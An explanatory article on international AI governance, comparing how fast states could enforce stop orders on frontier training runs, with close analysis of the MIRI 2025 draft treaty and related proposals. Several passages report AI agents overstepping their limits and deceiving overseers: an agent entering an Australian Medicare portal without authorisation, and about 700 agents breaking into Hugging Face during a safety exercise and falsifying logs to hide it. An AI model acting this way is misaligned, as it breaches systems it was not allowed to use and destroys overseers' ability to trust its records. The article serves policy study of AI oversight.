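# Mutual enforcement clauses agreed in advance in proposed international AI agreements

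## Why stopping an AI project in another country takes months

A mutual enforcement clause is a term in an international agreement that commits states in advance to act when a stated event occurs. In proposals for governing artificial intelligence, the required act is usually a halt. If one government finds that a training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce an AI model) has become too dangerous to continue, the other parties must stop comparable work in their own territory, or at least respond within a fixed time. The clauses cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a handful of companies build, most of them in the United States and China. No known agreement between states puts such a clause in force for frontier AI, but detailed treaty drafts exist, including the MIRI draft agreement of 2025.

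The argument for agreeing on enforcement in advance is that a model can finish training, or someone can copy it, while diplomats are still discussing whether it is dangerous.

A stop order is a binding instruction from a public authority to pause or end a training run, a deployment or a whole class of activity. A company that pauses out of concern or at a minister's informal request is not under a stop order. The trigger is the event or finding that starts the duty to stop under an agreement, such as a training run above an agreed size or an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) breaking out of a test environment. A mirroring duty obliges a state to issue and enforce its own stop order when another party has issued one. The default outcome is what happens if nobody acts before the deadline set by an agreement. Without an agreement, the project continues by default,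 so a government that wants it to continue does not have to act.

### Where a stop order loses its force

A state can make rules for people outside its borders, as the United States often does for its own companies, but it usually cannot enforce them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Seizing servers or cutting a data centre's electricity would be an exercise of that power. A Norwegian stop order addressed to a laboratory in Texas therefore creates no duty under American law.

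Someone has to turn that news into a domestic order, but mutual legal assistance between prosecutors is slow, and courts generally refuse to enforce another state's public-law orders.

A government that cannot order a foreign project to stop can still put pressure on it by restricting its access to computing power. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A provider can end a training run the same day by cutting off rented computing, but a ban on chip sales slows only the next run, because the current one can continue on installed hardware.

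The pressure also weakens as the target country learns to do without American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip the country can buy under licence. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump conceded China would make its own chips if America did not sell them. The pressure strains diplomatic relations too. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the new rules in the same week that the two presidents were to discuss cooperation on AI safety.

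### Six steps from detection to verification

"Months" is too coarse a measure for comparing one arrangement with another. Cross-border enforcement breaks down into six steps, each with its own clock.

| Step | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | the dangerous event happens | the operator or a public authority knows of it |
| Notification | the operator or a public authority knows of it | the government that must act knows of it |
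| The foreign state's decision | that government knows of it | it resolves to stop the project, or refuses |
| A domestic legal order there | it resolves to stop the project | an order that binds the operator is in force |
| Compliance by the operator | the order is in force | the computation or the service has ended |
| Verification | the operator reports a halt | the other state has good grounds to believe it |

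Real cases are less orderly than the table. Inspectors can start work before the last machine is off, and an operator may comply early because it expects an order. Notification often takes two steps, from the company to its own government and from that government to a foreign one, and a delay in either step holds up everything after it.

A mirroring duty would remove most or all of the foreign state's decision, because the government would have agreed to act when it signed and would only have to check that the trigger had occurred. The domestic legal order is harder to remove, because in many countries a treaty binds the state but does not bind companies until a statute or a regulator's order applies to them. The duty would hardly change detection unless the parties also agreed on monitoring.

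### The chip export controls of 2022 and 2023

Semiconductor export controls offer a case in which it is possible to measure how long one state takes to copy another's restriction when nothing obliges it to. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published rules meant to keep China from obtaining or making advanced chips. American companies dominate parts of the market for chip-making machines, but ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan also sell machines that advanced factories cannot easily do without. Unless the Dutch and Japanese governments adopted similar restrictions, Chinese factories could keep buying from those companies. A halt to AI development has the same weakness when only one country observes it.

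| Date | Event | Days since the US rules |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | United States publishes its rules | 0 |
| 27 January 2023 | Officials of the three countries reportedly reach an understanding in Washington | 112 |
| 8 March 2023 | Dutch government announces its plan to parliament | 152 |
| 31 March 2023 | Japan publishes draft rules for comment | 175 |
| 23 May 2023 | Japan issues the final rules | 228 |
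| 30 June 2023 | Netherlands publishes its regulation | 266 |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan's rules take effect | 289 |
| 1 September 2023 | Dutch rules take effect | 329 |

Detection and notification took almost no time in these cases because there was nothing to detect and the American rules were public. Nearly all of Japan's 289 days and the Netherlands' 329 went into deciding and then issuing a domestic legal order. If the public announcement marks the end of the decision, Japan took 175 days to decide and another 114 to make the law, and the Netherlands took 152 and 177. A mirroring duty could at best have saved the days before the announcements. The lawmaking would still have been necessary unless parliament had already given some authority the power to act at once.

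These figures could be too high or too low as a baseline for AI. Neither government faced an emergency, and both gave industry time to prepare. Ministers frightened by an escaping model would presumably move faster. On the other hand, Japan and the Netherlands are American allies, the three governments had discussed the subject before October 2022, and their final rules overlapped without being identical. A rival state asked to halt its own leading laboratory would have far stronger reasons to refuse. The case also involved future sales, which an exporter can stop by not shipping, and it did not deal with verification. This single episode suggests that allies acting without urgency take most of a year to copy a restriction when they have no prior duty to do so.

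### A shutdown with no border to cross

In June 2026 the US government's use of export controls reportedly led Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to disable two of its newest systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* says the Fable 5 shutdown showed that Washington can switch off the most powerful models "overnight". That is a journalist's description, not a measured time in hours. Because the US government had power over the company that had to carry out the halt, it did not need to notify a foreign ministry or wait for a foreign cabinet.

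Compliance was also technically easy. Anthropic ran the models itself and its customers reached them over the internet, so it could end the service for everybody. A developer that has published its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cannot do this, because every downloaded copy runs independently of the developer. The June episode ended a deployment, so it is weaker evidence about stopping training runs, which a government would first have to know about.

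Even in the United States, it is unsettled who should hold such a power. About a month after the shutdown, which TechCentral calls chaotic, the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed a plan by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Under the plan, a standards body backed by the US government and funded by the laboratories would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first and later required for entry to the US market. Critics say the plan may still leave the US government in control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models. Hassabis would apply his standards to models from every country but does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers comply. Closing the US market to an untested Chinese model would keep it from American customers,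 but its developer could continue training it in China.

### The Australian health portal

Detecting an incident and notifying a government can take months, before any government has a decision to make. According to the reported timeline, an agent built by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of the entry in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, confirms that Australia reported a breach of a government health data portal by an OpenAI agent but gives no dates, so these day counts are less certain than those for the chip controls.

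Going by these dates, detection took between 44 and 74 days, depending on when in August the company found out, and notification took between 10 and 40. Together they took 84 days, during which Australia could not have asked the United States for anything. If an agreement had set a 48-hour deadline running from notification, that deadline would have started on 10 September. To shorten the 84 days, the parties would need to require companies to look for such events and report them within a fixed time.

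Detection may also get harder. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. An operator with unreliable records may not know it has something to report.

The experts VOA interviewed disagreed, in effect, about whether a case like the Medicare one should trigger an international alert. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought a likely trigger was unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would include the Medicare case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, a quiet intrusion into a data portal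 might not qualify. Triolo added that the American and Chinese governments would each need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on a threshold for alerting each other.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

On 21 September, 22 political leaders signed the broadest statement of the year, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, launched it. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa and the president of the European Commission also signed, but the American and Chinese leaders did not. The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, and they ask governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious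 incidents. They also want UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

That last phrase resembles a trigger clause, in which crossing a threshold requires a response. Here the response is a meeting, and the Call does not say what the states would have to do once they had met. It contains no duty to halt. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call is not binding and specifies no thresholds. Its most practical contribution would be to detection and notification, if governments acted on the request for shared incident reports.

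The United States and China have gone further on paper by agreeing to a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents, which they announced after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House prefers to call the technology "super intelligence". Both mention exchanging views on "risks and benefits", but neither mentions stopping anything. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent lead the dialogue under the existing trade consultations. They had already held a first session in September, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

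Of the six steps, the channel covers only notification, and much of that step is still undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Little had changed seven weeks later. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct line on which each government could warn the other of a serious incident, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether it was working. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public statements also did not specify who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed consequence, a government that receives an alert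 has to decide how to respond and has no deadline for doing so, as was the case for Japan and the Netherlands in October 2022.

Bessent has said that later discussions could take up protocols for responding to critical threats, including uncontrollable autonomous agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. This is the closest these talks have come to addressing a halt. Such a protocol might include a duty to shut the agent down, but it might just as well only list emergency contacts. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

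Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump, who had resisted new rules in September, told reporters that they would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent reported a further understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if fully enforced, it would govern how armed forces use AI and would not restrict what laboratories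 train.

The two governments then set 27 November for the next session of the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by 聯合新聞網, part of Taiwan's United Daily News group. No outcome from that session is known. Bessent had announced that the dialogue would cover testing advanced models before release, human control of the technology and the alert channel, but he did not list a duty to halt.

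## The MIRI draft agreement of 2025

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published a full treaty text for halting frontier AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) aims to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence until the world knows how to do it safely, which the researchers think could take decades. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its fifteen articles come with notes on precedents, mostly from arms control. The researchers call their numbers best guesses, and they leave many technical definitions to annexes that negotiators would still have to write.

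Under the draft, two bodies run the agreement. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General whom the Council appoints, receives reports on training runs, coordinates inspections and can order a pause in a run. Other states may join the agreement, but they have no vote on the Council unless its members admit them.

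### Approval before a run

Article IV sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic steps they use, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Every party must ban runs above 10^24 FLOP within its jurisdiction. For post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP. The authors see no way to stop people from using the many large models whose weights have already been released, but they think governments can prevent large modifications. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without oversight.

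The ban starts below the amount of training compute that developers had already used in 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year. The agreement would therefore stop all new frontier training when it took effect, without anyone having to show that a particular model was dangerous. The authors would prefer a limit on what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

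Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP require permission. The party whose laboratory plans the run must report it to the Technical Body in advance and supply the training code, data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China check at the training facility that the code uses only methods from an approved list. Both must agree in writing before the run begins, and either may refuse or demand changes. This is dual approval, a rule that an activity may start only if two or more states each agree. It applies in every member country, so a company in Britain would need written approval from the American and Chinese sides, but the British government would have no equivalent vote.

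Under this rule, the laboratory cannot start the run if even one inspector refuses or does not answer. The inspectors have no deadline and need not give reasons, so a government could delay a rival's harmless project for commercial advantage, and the rival could do the same in return. The Technical Body may exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but either Council member can veto an exemption.

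An earlier version of the text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had the opposite default. Laboratories had to report runs of this size to a proposed international agency and could go ahead if it did not respond within 30 days, a rule known as deemed consent. The agency could extend its review as often as it liked, so a well-run agency would have lost no control, but an overworked or deadlocked one would have let runs through.

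### A pause during a run

After a training run has begun, the Technical Body may ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the Technical Body can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to continue. Article IV does not define "worrisome" or set a deadline for compliance.

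A pause order must then take effect in the country where the machines are located. Article I obliges each party to carry out the agreement's measures, which presumably include pause orders. To enforce the ban on certain AI research, Article IX requires each party to give a domestic agency the job of imposing penalties and to amend its statutes where necessary. Article IV contains no such requirement for training runs. A government could therefore join, receive a pause order and find that none of its officials had the legal power to enforce it. Congress passed the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, a year after the convention took effect. A similar gap here would leave the Technical Body's orders without force in the United States, the country that matters most.

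The Technical Body can pause only training. The agent that entered the Australian health portal ran on a model already in use, so the Technical Body could not have suspended that model in response. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and argue for stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because controls on running finished models would have to be more invasive.

### Who could block a pause

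Article III gives each Council member a veto over the Technical Body's decisions, including pause orders. The US government could therefore block a pause at an American laboratory by itself, and the Chinese government could do the same for a Chinese one. France or Japan, without a seat on the Council, could not protect their laboratories this way. The pause order is thus weakest in the two countries where companies build most frontier models.

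The pause order stands until a member objects. This is better than requiring both members to agree first, because the pause stays in place if a government is distracted or hesitant. But the draft sets no time limit for a veto and does not require an explanation, so a government determined to continue could end the pause within an hour.

The table shows how an objection from the US or Chinese government would affect measures concerning an American laboratory. For a Chinese laboratory, the results are the same with the two governments swapped.

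| Measure | If the US government objects | If the Chinese government objects |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The run does not start | The run does not start |
| Pausing a run in progress | The run continues | The run continues |
| Inspecting a suspected site | No inspection | No inspection |
| Keeping an urgent rule change beyond 30 days | The change lapses | The change lapses |
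| Finding that the United States broke the agreement | No finding | No finding |

China can stop an American project before a run begins, even if the American government objects, but not during the run, because the computation continues if the two governments disagree. Dual approval is also stronger for practical reasons. A refusal comes before the laboratory has spent money on the run and before there is a dangerous model to copy. The inspectors are already on site, so nobody has to find the project or alert a foreign ministry.

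If Washington vetoed a pause order, Beijing could still respond by refusing to approve any further American runs. Beijing would know what the monitors had found because Article X requires the Technical Body to give all its information to both governments. Dual approval therefore adds pressure to comply with the pause order, although it would not stop the run already in progress.

The earlier version made blocking much harder. Its Executive Council had 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and no state had a veto. If the members could not reach consensus within 24 hours, they decided substantive matters by majority vote. In the later text, Scher and colleagues reduce the Council to two members, the United States and China, because they think its decision-making should reflect where power over AI lies and because fewer members can act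 more quickly. Both reasons are reasonable, and the two countries might never sign a treaty that let 13 other states outvote them. But either country can now stop the Council from acting against it, and if the Council later expanded, each new member would also have a veto.

### Emergency changes to the limits

The Director-General also has a power that could work as a stop order, although the authors do not present it that way. If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

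If the Director-General lowered the ban threshold to 10^23 FLOP while a laboratory was partway through an approved run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the run would exceed the new limit and the government responsible for it would have to halt it. The same change would stop every comparable run in both countries on the same day.

The draft is unclear on whether one Council member could veto the change before the 30 days ended, though negotiators could settle this with one sentence. Under Article III, such changes "remain in effect for thirty days", which suggests that they survive an objection. But according to the accompanying note on the article, any member can veto the Technical Body's quick decisions. If the 30 days are guaranteed, this is the fastest binding halt in the draft, and it applies to the United States and China as well as everyone else. Otherwise, it is as weak as an ordinary pause order.

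### Finding a hidden run

If a developer hides a training run, enforcement depends on finding its chips. Article V requires every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each party has 120 days from the agreement's start to locate and consolidate its clusters and submit a register of them, which it must then update at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips must give the Technical Body 14 days' notice and obtain its approval. Article VI requires new chips to be tracked from the factory onwards, and production to stop wherever monitoring is not feasible.

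These deadlines are optimistic for small sites. According to an appendix to the draft, authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 1,000 by day 10, but might not reach the smallest covered clusters until the second year. The parties would therefore probably miss the 120-day deadline for some small clusters. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the unfinished draft, Scher (2025) was confident about large data centres, which use about as much power as a town, and much less so about small ones. He also called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

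Informants could fill some of the gaps. Article X provides them with confidential channels and protection from retaliation, and it obliges parties to offer them asylum. It also requires the Technical Body to protect informants' identities, but forbids the Body to withhold any information from the United States or China. The article does not explain how these two duties fit together, so it is unclear whether the Chinese government would receive a Chinese engineer's report of a secret state project.

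Under Article VII, unlike under the pause order, uncertainty leads to a halt. If the Technical Body judges that it cannot verify what a facility's chips are doing, the operator must power them off, and inspectors or approved instruments must confirm that they stay off. That judgement can still be vetoed. The article also envisages mechanisms that would let the Council disable chips remotely when it cannot verify compliance. As long as the Council acts by consensus, neither member's chips could be disabled this way without its consent, whereas under other proposals chips would need continuing approval from several states to keep running.

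Article IV requires a party that discovers a run above the limits to report it to the Technical Body and halt it. The halt needs no prior vote, and the run may resume only with the Technical Body's approval. Either Council member can veto that approval, so the veto here favours keeping the run halted. China, for example, could prevent a discovered American run from restarting.

The duty to halt training runs is worded too broadly, because it covers any run that a party discovers, even outside its own territory. Read literally, it would require the United States to halt a run it had found in China, where it has no legal power to do so. The duty makes sense only for the state with jurisdiction over the run. It would work well against a company deceiving its own government, but poorly against a project that the government itself was hiding.

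### From suspicion to inspection

Most of the draft's short deadlines apply once one state suspects another. Under Article XI, a party with a concern notifies the other party and sends a copy to the Director-General and the Council. The accused state then faces two consultation deadlines. It must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and clarify the matter within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 10 days for clarification. The authors shortened this to 5 days and suspect that even that may be too long for AI.

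If the answer does not satisfy the concerned party, it can take the matter to the Council and ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a site that another party suspects of a violation. It may also request one under Article X at the outset. The Council must approve the inspection by consensus, and the host state must then grant access within 24 hours. Officials may meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, but the article does not require the operator to switch off the machines while the inspectors travel. Both the inspected and the requesting party must have approved the inspectors, so the Technical Body has to keep lists of approved inspectors ready. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

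| Step | Time allowed | If the time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging a concern | 36 hours | No stated consequence |
| Clarifying it | 5 days | The concerned party may turn to the Council |
| Council decision on an inspection | No limit | No inspection |
| Access to the site | 24 hours from the Council's decision | The host is in breach |
| Council ruling on a violation | No limit | No ruling |
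| Compliance with a pause order | No limit | No stated consequence |
| Halting a discovered run | No limit | No stated consequence |

If the Council agreed at once, inspectors could enter a site about a day after the request. A party that first waited for clarification would need at least six days. Either would be much faster than the months Japan and the Netherlands took to follow the American chip controls, but both times assume that the Council decides immediately, and it has no deadline for deciding. The draft gives states deadlines in hours for replying and admitting inspectors, but sets no deadline for stopping the computation.

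The lack of a deadline matters most when the accused state sits on the Council, because the draft does not exclude a member from decisions about itself. If China suspected a secret data centre in Nevada, the United States could answer within 36 hours, provide an unconvincing clarification on the fifth day and then withhold its consent to an inspection, all without missing a deadline. Under the earlier version, a majority of the 15 members could have sent inspectors without that consent.

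### No duty to copy another state's order

No article requires one state to copy another's stop order, even between the United States and China, which lead the agreement. If the US government ordered an American laboratory to halt a training run because of something it had learned about the method, China would not have to stop Chinese laboratories from using the same method.

Each party must enforce the same FLOP limits at home, halt prohibited runs it discovers there, and carry out the Technical Body's orders. Article I also obliges the parties to help one another, but only against development in states outside the agreement, and a party can meet this obligation simply by not obstructing the others.

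Article VIII, on restricted research, comes closest to linking one country's enforcement to another's. It forbids parties to fund, host or provide chips for prohibited research. The paper's example is a company in one country whose employee in a second country remotely operates chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop the part of the work in its own country. That duty would come from the shared prohibition, however, and would not depend on any of them issuing an order first.

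The Technical Body could still extend one country's stop order to the other. If the American government reported what it had found, the Technical Body could pause all runs that used the method, in both China and the United States. It could also remove the method from the list of approved techniques, which would keep it out of later runs. Either decision would have the same effect as a mirroring duty, unless one of the two governments vetoed it.

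There is a good reason to send the order through a common body: under a direct mirroring duty, a state could halt a minor project of its own to force a rival to halt a major one. The Technical Body would first judge whether the danger was real and which runs shared it. But this judgement takes time, and although the order could take effect without China's prior approval, China could still veto it. The veto brings back the decision by a foreign government that agreement in advance was supposed to remove.

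### Protective Actions

Even if the Council cannot agree, Article XII allows any party to take Protective Actions when it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is breaking the agreement to develop superintelligence, or is about to. These actions may include cyberattacks on a project, the seizure of chips or military strikes on AI hardware. Article II makes the developer's aim easier to prove, because it presumes that unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence.

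The action must be necessary and proportionate, and force is a last resort. Except in emergencies, other measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first. The acting state must explain its purpose publicly, name its targets and state the conditions under which it will stop. Other parties promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or retaliate against it. The Council reviews every action but need not approve it beforehand. A finding of misuse would again require consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

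In their note on Article XI, Scher and colleagues call the timetable "aggressive" and hope it is fast enough that parties will wait for a ruling before they take Protective Actions. They add that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security.

The consultation deadlines could plausibly prevent attacks over false alarms, but they are less suited to stopping prohibited runs. If satellite images show an unexplained rise in a factory's power use, five days may be enough to establish that it smelts aluminium, and a government that expects an answer within days has a reason to wait. However, if a Council member really has violated the agreement, it can block the ruling that the other state is waiting for, and a fast run could finish before the consultations do. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach the 10^24 limit in about 1.2 days, which is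 less than the time allowed for acknowledging the first message. A government convinced of the danger would have little reason to wait.

The legal basis for using force is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and the authors' claim that AI may require pre-emptive self-defence stretches the provision a long way. A treaty could bar its members from retaliating, but it could not remove the rights of states that never joined.

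The MIRI draft's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In both cases strong states acted against a weaker one without nuclear weapons. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, would risk war between nuclear powers. The draft argues that an explicit threat strengthens deterrence. That may be true against a small state outside the agreement, but between the two states that hold the veto, the threat is least credible in the cases where the agreement offers no other way to force a halt.

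### Leaving the agreement

A government could lawfully escape a pause order by withdrawing from the agreement. Article XV permits withdrawal when extraordinary events have put a country's supreme interests at risk, a condition common in arms control treaties, but requires 12 months' notice. During that period, the country must cooperate in removing all covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory, or make them permanently inoperable. After withdrawing, it can still be a target of Protective Actions.

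MIRI acknowledges that its withdrawal conditions go beyond those it could readily find in existing treaties. The conditions are meant to stop a country from using membership to build up its computing power and then leaving to race ahead. A state that followed the procedure would leave without the hardware to do so. It is uncertain whether a state would follow it, and MIRI cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to develop nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

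Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of only 4 months. He assumes a similar limit on computing power, with China and the NATO countries as members, but is concerned with a different danger. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement that had been far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The members need to be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead of that country.

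Finke therefore bases the notice period on construction times. The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took about 4. A member that gave notice when construction began could resume training at about the time the outsider's facility opened. He notes that 4 months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements, so most require longer. Some arms control treaties have used similar periods, such as 3 months in New START and the Biological Weapons Convention and 6 months in the original START treaty.

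Finke's estimate depends on the limit being roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. The MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP is much lower, so an outsider could reach it with a far smaller facility, which would presumably take less time to build. His method would therefore point to a notice period shorter than 4 months for the MIRI draft. He also assumes that members cannot prevent or predict the outsider's growth in computing power. Effective tracking of chip production, as in Article VI, would weaken the case for a quick exit. If no capable country remained outside, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

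Finke wants a departing member to be able to compete, whereas under the MIRI draft it would have given up its chips by the time it was free to use them. For a stop order, the MIRI draft's longer notice period is clearly better, because a government that gave notice on the day it received the order would remain legally bound for a year, compared with about 120 days under Finke's proposal. But a shorter period might persuade a hesitant government to sign. Finke argues that states will prefer an agreement with a plausible way out because their view of AI's risks may change quickly.

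### Missing political will

Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states implemented it now, but they concede in their abstract that the political will "does not yet exist". They describe the United States and China in mid-2025 as not concerned enough to halt AI development. They kept the concession about political will in the abstract when they published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026.

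The drafters answer that leaders would act if they understood the risk. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement adds that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. That may be true, but support for action after a crisis would not settle who gives up a veto. The draft already asks both countries to abandon frontier training, admit each other's inspectors and let a rival refuse their research projects. Removing the veto over pause orders would be a further demand, and the move from a 15-member council to a two-member one suggests that the drafters doubted the major powers would accept it.

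The authors also describe a gradual route in which the two countries would begin with a joint declaration and limited transparency, then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. The incident channel that the American and Chinese governments have announced belongs to the second stage, but their public statements contained no commitment to notify each other before large training runs.

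## Drafts that give a shared body power to license or stop training

The MIRI draft gives the United States and China vetoes because their governments would jointly control one body. Earlier proposals divided control over AI training differently. Some left licensing to national regulators working under common rules, and one would have judged whole countries by how well they regulate. A licence here is official permission to train a model, run a data centre or operate as an AI developer.

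*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023), is a template for governments that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, the threshold MIRI also chose two years later. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), proposed an organisation that would certify countries, with trade restrictions on those that failed. In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti, Tolga Bilge and colleagues. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), reviewed the field and recommended a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would give the deciding role to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

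### One licensing body, national licences or certified countries

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the most centralised design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other advanced projects, though companies could still build narrow systems. A member would rarely need a foreign government to stop a frontier company, because no such company would be operating lawfully, but the members would need a way to stop the consortium itself. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for an international research institute, so their rules would also apply to a body like MAGIC. The MIRI draft is less extreme because it lets companies train below its ban if American and Chinese inspectors both approve.

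Under *A Narrow Path*, countries would first pass laws and create institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, and international institutions would follow in a second phase. A related brief by ControlAI would turn the safety institutes into independent national regulators that license frontier developers and oversee models before, during and after development. Having these regulators in place first would help cross-border enforcement, because a country could skip much of the work of turning policy into law when a treaty partner reported a problem. Japan and the Netherlands needed months to do that work for the chip policies they had announced.

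Under the certification plan, national regulators also issue the licences, but a new International AI Organization (IAIO) checks the regulators. It would certify a country if its laws met international standards and its authorities could enforce them. Trager and colleagues borrow the idea from civil aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well countries fight money laundering and lists those that do badly. They sketch three licences that a certified country might have to require:

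- one for each frontier model trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, for which the developer would submit its training procedure, data and hardware in advance
- one for companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power
- one for data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips, whose operators could not supply computing power to unlicensed companies or projects

Some proposals apply different controls at different levels of risk. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, would leave low-risk AI to national choice, coordinate licences for riskier systems, confine very risky ones to an international joint laboratory and prohibit those posing extreme risks until adequate safety measures existed. Bilge's treaty blueprint, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, sets compute thresholds for a similar scheme.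 A joint laboratory would develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### What would trigger a stop

The compute-cap treaty relies mainly on compute thresholds. Members prohibit AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP, and regulate those above a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP. Developers of systems between the two must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits, information security and predictions of dangerous capabilities. Each government must also have an emergency plan, which could include stopping a training run "before or immediately after it crosses the Moratorium Threshold".

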